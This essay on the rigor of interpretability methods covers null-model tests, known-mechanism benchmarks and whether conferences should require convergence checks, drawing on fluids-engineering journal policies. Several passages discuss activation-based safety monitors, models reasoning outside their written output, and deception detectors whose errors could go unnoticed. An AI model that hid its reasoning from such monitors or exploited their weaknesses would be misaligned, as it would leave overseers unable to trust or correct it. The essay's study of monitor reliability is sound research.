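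A convergence test would not catch any of this. Integrated gradients converges on a random network as steps are added, and its scores add up to the right total. Catching the problem requires running the whole analysis on a null model, a network known to lack the claimed structure. According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients and integrated gradients pass Adebayo and colleagues' check because their maps change a lot when the weights do. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of making sharp pictures, fails it. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is right, since scores can change with the weights and still be wrong.

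The *Dead Salmons* paper turns the idea into a significance test:

1. Analyse the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on B null networks.
3. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough for a single test at the usual 5% level. Testing each of 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among them, would take at least 239 null networks. Using the best layer's score as the statistic, for the null networks as well as the trained one, requires only one test, so 20 null networks are enough.

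The paper applies the test to three probes, with 100 null networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | What the null randomises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | The whole network | No layer beats the null |
| Parts of speech | BERT | The whole network | Only the middle layers beat the null |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the null |

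On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. That result isn't enough to conclude that BERT represents sentiment throughout, although the usual analysis would have reported this. A random network also gives different words different vectors, so a probe trained on those vectors can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers. The accuracies were also probably noisy, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and BERT's activations have 768 numbers. Repeating the test with different numbers of training sentences would show whether low statistical power explains the result.

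The result for places depends on which trained weights the null network keeps. Pythia's embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, which suggests that they add to what the embeddings contain. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the comparison would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography. The choice of what to randomise is therefore a defining setting, unlike the number of null networks, which is a numerical one.

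Circuit studies often use a null that is easier to beat. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size from the same trained model, and the real circuits did better every time. This rules out the possibility that any set of that size would work as well. But a random set of edges will often lack something the task needs, so it is not very hard to beat. The comparison also can't show that the search would find nothing in an untrained network.

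### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can use null models to check what a method reports when there is nothing to find, but they need a network with a known mechanism to check whether the method finds it.

Engineers can get known answers from the method of manufactured solutions. To test a program that solves u″ = s, for example, an engineer can pick u = sin x, differentiate twice to get s = −sin x, and give the program only s and the values of u at the two ends. The solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the aim is only to find mistakes in the code.

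Interpretability methods try to identify a network's mechanism, so researchers can test them against a known answer by choosing a mechanism and building a network that implements it. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) does this by compiling short programs into a transformer's weights, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

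Even then, the right circuit can depend on the type of ablation, as it did in the compiled network that Miller and colleagues studied. Anyone who builds such a test has to state the ablation along with the circuit.

The bigger worry is that trained networks don't look like compiled ones. McCann's hand-written solution to the bracket task used 3 attention heads and 15 MLP neurons. The trained network had 8 heads, of which ACDC kept 6, and none of its 512 neurons was idle. Across 220,738 inputs, the neurons in its first MLP activated in 67,313 different combinations. A method that can recover 3 heads and 15 neurons from a compiled network might still fail on the trained one.

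McCann objects that compiled references contain what the programmer wrote, which may not be what the trained model does. McCann's alternative was to simplify the trained network's own weights without changing what it computes, then label the parts. This is more realistic, but the correct answer is no longer known in advance. The labels come from the same kind of analysis that needs testing, and because the simplified copy computes the same thing as the original network, its predictions match whether or not the labels are correct.

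InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides networks that contain known circuits but have weights more like those of an ordinary model. The networks learn by gradient descent, with added training that swaps activations between inputs and penalises a network if its output doesn't change as the chosen circuit predicts. However, the training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and the backup pathways in ordinary models are one of the main reasons that circuit-finding methods disagree.

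Makou and colleagues let training run freely and established the answer afterwards. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Direct ablation showed that six of the trained networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, their procedure detected that the circuits differed in function as well as in edges. This makes it more believable that, when the procedure found no functional difference between the circuits for rare and common words, there was none, or at least none as large as in these six networks.

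Failure on a network with a known mechanism is strong evidence against a method, because a method that can't find a clean, isolated circuit is unlikely to find a tangled one. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the code works and that the method can find mechanisms of that kind and size when they have little redundancy. Testers could make these networks more like ordinary trained ones by adding difficulties one at a time. A compiled network with a deliberate backup head would be a good start, since its builder would know whether a search should return one head or two.

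## Should the checks be required?

Interpretability is starting to matter outside research papers. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a model's output shows less of how it reached its answer. Monitors that inspect the model's activations could help, and Anthropic already runs some in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

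An unconverged score in a paper about GPT-2 small may mislead a few researchers. The same mistake in a tool that watches a deployed model could hide something people need to see. The argument for making the checks compulsory goes like this:

1. Most interpretability results are approximations.
2. Errors that nobody controlled have changed conclusions.
3. The checks detect such errors at an acceptable cost.
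4. Researchers don't run the checks often enough when they are optional.
5. So conferences and journals should require them.

Someone could accept the first four and still reject the fifth, because a rule can do harm or simply not work.

### Most results are approximations

Researchers who patch activations exactly, or who test a finished circuit by ablation, don't need a step-size sweep. But they still report averages over a sample of prompts, so they have a sampling error to estimate. The premise therefore holds for nearly every quantitative paper, provided that the required check depends on the kind of approximation. The AIAA allows for this in its policy by asking authors to address the criteria "as applicable".

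Another difficulty is that Richardson extrapolation assumes the error shrinks at a steady rate, which may not be true in a network with sharp bends. Engineers have the same trouble with shock waves, where a flow changes abruptly. In such cases the AIAA guidance accepts first-order methods instead of the second-order ones it otherwise asks for, but authors still have to quantify the error. An interpretability researcher whose observed order makes no sense could likewise leave out the extrapolation and report how much the answer changed between step counts.

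### Uncontrolled error has changed conclusions

Poor numerical approximations have affected interpretability results. Attribution patching moved an important head in GPT-2 small from 7th place to 27th, circuits for the Greater-Than task failed with two integration steps, and part of the bad reputation of influence functions comes from poorly solved equations.

A sceptic can answer that the most striking reversals had other causes. The indirect-object circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on which ablation researchers used. The two-direction account of truth depended on one layer, and several lie detectors were detecting the system prompt. No convergence test would have caught any of these problems. Researchers also found many of the numerical failures while checking their own methods, before anyone else had relied on the results.

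This objection is largely right. It is hard to name a published circuit that researchers withdrew because doubling the number of steps changed the result. However, people can only find numerical errors by recalculating results, and few results have been recalculated. The examples support requiring several kinds of check. Convergence tests should be among them because they are easy to run, even though checks on prompts and ablations may well catch more mistakes.

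### The checks are affordable

Zhang and Wang estimate that computing ten-step integrated gradients for every attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with at least 8 billion parameters. Repeating that at 20 and 40 steps would bring the total to 175 GPU-days. If every paper on such a model had to include this check, many university groups would have to go back to studying GPT-2.

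But nobody needs that calculation, because an exact patch measures the same effect in one forward pass, while ten steps take about as much compute as 30. If running time follows these counts, exact patches on every head would take about 20 GPU-hours instead of 600. Checking only 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take less than half an hour. (The 25 days may also be too high. With the 50 to 200 prompts that Zhang and Wang used on this model, it works out at one to four seconds per step, which is slow for short prompts.)

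The paper's own correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task at this scale. On GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged by its warning score gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But calculating the score also takes a lot of compute, so exact patches are still the better use of a few spare GPU-hours.

Page limits are not much of an obstacle either. The template from NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, limits papers to nine pages but doesn't count the checklist or technical appendices.

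### Researchers don't check enough on their own

Some researchers test convergence without being told to, and some have published the results even when their methods failed. Others have corrected the field's mistakes from outside it. One could argue that science should work this way and that no rule is needed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a related problem. A claim that a head causes a behaviour needs assumptions, for example that patching the head doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten well-known papers stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Eight relied fully or partly on a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without explaining what else had to be true.

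A second audit of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions. This adds very little, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. The first audit used the papers themselves, but Lin and Liu hand-picked them and only one person did the coding. Neither audit counted convergence tests. Such a count would be easy to do and would be better evidence about this premise than either audit.

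One of Lin and Liu's findings even supports keeping the checks optional. By their stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders in the larger audit used a validation score in place of assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think published warnings about patching have had some effect. If so, criticism can change habits without a requirement, though the samples are small and the figures also come from abstracts.

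Authors still have an incentive to skip the checks. Doubling the number of steps may weaken a result, and reviewers rarely object if an author hasn't tried it. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026), reviewers assess whether the methods are appropriate and the claims well supported, but the guidelines don't mention numerical convergence. The conference's checklist covers error bars, but according to a copy of its guidance, *Paper information checklist*, authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation.

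Researchers also adopt habits from earlier papers without retesting them, as they did with the five-step setting for EAP-IG. Copying a setting from a respected paper is normal, and reviewers are unlikely to object.

### What the engineering journals did

Engineers faced the same question in 1986, when the Journal of Fluids Engineering published the first version of its *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*. A version with ten criteria followed in 1993. Under the 1993 text, the journal won't consider a paper on a numerical solution unless the authors test systematically for discretisation error and estimate the accuracy of their answer. They must show results on significantly different grids, explain when they stopped iterating, and use a method that is at least second order in space.

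Under one of the ten criteria, authors may compare a simulation with an experiment, but "reasonable agreement" does not justify a calculation on a single grid, especially if the model has adjustable parameters. Two errors can cancel and produce a good match. Similarly, a circuit's high faithfulness does not prove that the scores used to find it were accurate, though interpretability researchers might use it as an excuse to skip convergence tests.

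The journal accepted that engineers would go on using single grids and first-order methods for practical work, but it didn't want to publish the results. It said it acted when it did because cheap workstations had become fast enough to make the demand reasonable.

The AIAA, the American society for aerospace engineers, adopted a shorter rule in January 1994. Its journals refuse papers that don't adequately address the accuracy of their numerical or experimental results. Each journal's editors decide how to apply the rule. Later guidance lists six numerical criteria and lets authors put the details in other documents. Authors should preferably estimate the error, but they may instead show how much the important results change from grid to grid.

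In 2008 the Journal of Fluids Engineering added the step-by-step procedure that ends in a grid convergence index. Its most useful feature may be that if authors use the recommended procedure, "the method per se will not be challenged in the paper review process". Authors may use another method, but reviewers will then judge whether it is adequate. The journal wanted to avoid long arguments during review, particularly over papers that apply existing methods. By then people had tried the index on several hundred cases, so the editors had some basis for the promise.

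None of these policies sets a maximum error. In one of the procedure's examples, the largest error is about 100%, because the velocity at that point is close to zero. The authors report this, add that it amounts to only 0.012 metres per second, and leave the reader to decide whether it matters. Reporting errors this way is a good answer to the complaint that interpretability has no agreed thresholds. A venue needs a threshold, such as the proposed 0.8 bar for circuit overlap, to reject unstable results, but it can require authors to report how unstable their results are without one.

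Other journals adopted similar rules. Computers & Fluids rejects manuscripts that lack the required assessment of accuracy. The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Guidelines for Use of Commercial Software and Diagnostics in Articles* added advice for authors who use commercial programs, which had become much better and easier to use over the previous ten years. Interpretability libraries have also become easier to use, and someone can now run integrated gradients with the default settings and never learn that the method has a step count.

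### Did the rules improve papers?

It is hard to tell whether the policies improved published results, because there seems to be no study comparing papers from before and after them. Computing also became far cheaper over the same years, so even a clear improvement would be difficult to credit to the policies. The 1993 policy prompted discussion in the journal itself, including a two-page response, *Comments on Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* (Shyy and Sindir, 1994).

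The most informative source is probably Roache's *Recent Developments in Verification and Validation* (2006). Roache had helped write the policies, so he had good reason to report success. He says they were spreading, with a new one at the journal *Clinical Biomechanics*, but he also describes researchers running the tests badly twenty years after the first policy.

Researchers often stopped iterating too early. Many judged the remaining error by how much the answer had changed in the last pass, which systematically underestimates it. Others stopped once the residual had fallen a thousandfold, a rule that Roache calls arbitrary and too lenient. Yet the 2008 procedure, which he co-wrote, still gives a thousandfold fall as the minimum, with a warning that it may not be enough.

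Another mistake was to refine the grid by different amounts in each direction and still use the usual formula for the observed order. Roache reports a test of this by Salas, who used a second-order code on a flow with a known exact solution. The observed order was 2.2 when Salas refined the grid equally in both directions and 9.94 when he did not. Since the error estimate divides by rᵖ − 1, an order of 9.94 makes the estimated error about 270 times smaller than an order of 2.2 does, for the same two answers and a refinement factor of 2. Salas said this misunderstanding was widespread in aerodynamics.

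A paper with this mistake could satisfy a rule that requires three grids and an observed order. But a reader who sees an order of 9.94 from a second-order method can tell that something went wrong, and would have no such clue if the paper had reported results from one grid and no observed order. The rules may have done more to expose bad practice than to end it, which would still be useful.

Agreement on the details came slowly, too. A committee of civil engineers worked for ten years on a guide to checking simulations of rivers and bays, then disagreed about whether to test numerical accuracy before or after adjusting the model to match measurements. Interpretability researchers will probably need more than one conference cycle to settle such questions.

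### Should conferences and journals require the checks?

The computer scientist Ben Recht has attacked the whole approach. In *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), he mocks the NeurIPS checklist's detailed advice on error bars and says nobody has explained whether or why such rules improve papers. He would accept them for approving medicines, where a regulator has to decide. In *Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025), the only mandate he argues for is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

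Recht's alternative is worth taking seriously, because anyone with the code and prompts can double the number of steps. But it moves the work from the author, who already has everything set up, to readers, who may not have the hardware and most of whom won't bother. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, shares some of the worry about rules that only look rigorous, but asks what critics of the checklist would do instead about papers whose error bars nobody can interpret.

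A badly worded rule could make things worse. Suppose a conference asked for the mean and standard deviation over several step counts. For M(a) = a², one, two, four and eight steps gave 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875. The mean is 2.53 and the standard deviation 0.39, so the error bar runs from 2.14 to 2.92 and misses the true answer, 3. The eight-step answer alone was much closer than the mean. When answers approach the truth from one side, their average is further from it than the closest answer is. Roache makes the same objection to a proposal for averaging the results of different programs and grids.

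Even a sensible convergence test can give people too much confidence in a result. EAP-IG can converge to two-thirds of a component's exact effect. A box marked "converged" would then be accurate but misleading, so the form should also have fields for the value the calculation converged to and whether anyone compared it with an exact patch.

Exploratory work needs some protection. A researcher who notices an attention head behaving oddly should be able to report it without running a bootstrap first. Lan and colleagues think that interpretability benefited from having few rules in its early years, but they now want to start developing standards. NeurIPS has a category for highly novel ideas that are too large to validate in one paper. Even there, it expects strong support for the claims and leaves partly supported ideas to workshops. Labelling a result as exploratory and exempting it from most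 checks would fit this arrangement.

The hardest objection to answer is that conferences don't control the work that matters most for safety. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, and a company can deploy a monitor without publishing anything. A conference rule would influence these teams only through the habits their members form when writing and reviewing conference papers. Companies would have to apply a similar standard themselves, for instance in the safety reports they release with new models.

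The case for a requirement therefore rests more on judgement than on proof that such rules work. A short reporting rule with no pass mark seems worth trying, because it would take little effort to follow and would make errors easier to spot. The evidence doesn't support an elaborate checklist or automatic rejection below a fixed score.

### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

Lin and Liu also want conferences to change their checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each core one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. The proposal covers questions that convergence tests can't answer, such as whether a patch activates an unusual pathway.

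But an author could do all this and still use too few integration steps. The two ideas are easy to combine, since one of the numbered assumptions can be "our estimates are close to the exact effects", supported by a convergence test or some exact patches. Lin and Liu admit that authors might fill the section with boilerplate. They would tell reviewers to look for substance, which leaves the hardest part to people already short of time. Authors could also avoid the requirement by dropping causal language. That is fine if the claim itself becomes weaker, but readers may still draw the same causal conclusion from a list of "important" heads.

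Lan and colleagues propose a public platform instead. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and results too small for a paper, and guidelines would be based on whatever proved useful. These would set minimum requirements and stay open to revision, and nobody should rely on them until people had tested them in practice. This seems the most promising way to find good thresholds, because interpretability has far fewer trials to draw on than the several hundred behind the grid convergence index. But the platform depends on volunteers, and a correction may arrive after other people have built on the result.

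*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the example of an imagined translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only new sentences can show which, because a finer calculation on the old data can't separate the two.

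Reproducibility in the narrow sense is too weak to replace a convergence test, because anyone who repeats a five-step calculation with the same code and prompts will get the same number, with the same error. Lee and colleagues also want an interpretation to survive changes in the data, but they would also need to require that it survive changes in the numerical settings.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical standard. In it, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it now tries to solve concrete problems directly and measures progress by empirical feedback. If a method helps with a real task, small errors in its scores may not matter. This standard works well when someone can check the outcome, but less well for detecting deception, because researchers still lack examples they can label with confidence and a wrong score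 could go unnoticed for a long time.

### A graded rule

A sensible requirement would match the check to the claim, so that authors who claim less have less to do.

| Claim | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| "This pattern looks worth studying" | State the settings and label the result exploratory |
| "These words received this much credit" | Compare each attribution at three step counts, each double the last |
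| "This head contributes 30%" | Patch it exactly and give a standard error over prompts |
| "These are the most important heads" | Patch heads exactly on both sides of the cutoff, sample the rest at random, and resample the prompts |
| "This circuit suffices" | Measure faithfulness on new prompts, compare it with an empty circuit, and test each ablation that the wording covers |
| "The activations contain this information" | Test the probe on new data at several training-set sizes, with a control task or random network |
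| "The model uses this information" | Do the same and add an intervention |
| "Method A beats method B" | Refine both methods until the comparison settles |
| "People can rely on this monitor" | Run every check that applies, and test it on cases with known answers and on data like those it will meet in use |

The claim also determines how much error is acceptable. An error of 0.05 is too large if a head takes the last place on a list by a margin of 0.02, but it hardly matters if the margin is 0.5. If authors reported the error next to the margin, the field would not have to agree on a single error threshold.

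Two provisions from existing rules would help. Authors could skip a check if they gave a reason, as at NeurIPS, but they would then have to weaken the claim to match. Authors who lacked the computing time to patch every head could skip that check, but they couldn't then call twelve heads "the most important". And as at the Journal of Fluids Engineering, reviewers couldn't demand a different test of the same kind from authors who had run the recommended one.

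For example, suppose a paper studies how a model with 1,024 attention heads chooses the tense of a verb. The clean prompts start like "Yesterday the farmer" and the corrupted ones like "Nowadays the farmer". The metric is the logit of "planted" minus the logit of "plants". Over 300 pairs of prompts, it is 3.1 higher on the clean prompts than on the corrupted ones. The paper ranks the heads by attribution patching, and its abstract claims that it identifies the twelve most important heads, that head 7 in layer 14 contributes 30% of the effect, and that the twelve heads suffice for the behaviour.

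The 30% figure comes from an estimated effect of 0.93. Exact patches on the 300 pairs give a mean effect of 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the standard error is 0.035. The head's contribution is therefore 38%, give or take about two percentage points. The authors correct the number after this check, which takes 300 forward passes.

The list of heads takes more work. The authors patch the top 40 heads exactly, which takes 12,000 forward passes. The head in 19th place has an effect of 0.31, compared with 0.20 for the one in twelfth place, so they swap the two. They then patch 100 of the other 984 heads, chosen at random. None has an effect above 0.20, but at 95% confidence as many as 27 of the 984 could. Rather than patch all 1,024 heads, which would take 307,200 passes, the authors change the wording to "twelve heads with large effects". Resampling the prompts needs no further runs,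 and it shows that ten of the twelve stay on the list almost every time. The other two drop out in about 40% of the resamples, and the paper marks them as uncertain.

To test the claim that the twelve heads suffice, the authors replace the outputs of all the other heads with their averages and run the circuit on 200 new pairs. It keeps 84% of the effect, while an empty circuit keeps 9%, so the twelve heads clearly contribute. When the replacement values come from the corrupted prompts instead, the circuit keeps only 41%. The authors now state in the abstract that the twelve heads account for most of the effect when the other heads supply their average output.

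The authors also suggest in their discussion that the same heads might handle tense in French. They haven't tested this and don't need to, as long as they call it a guess.
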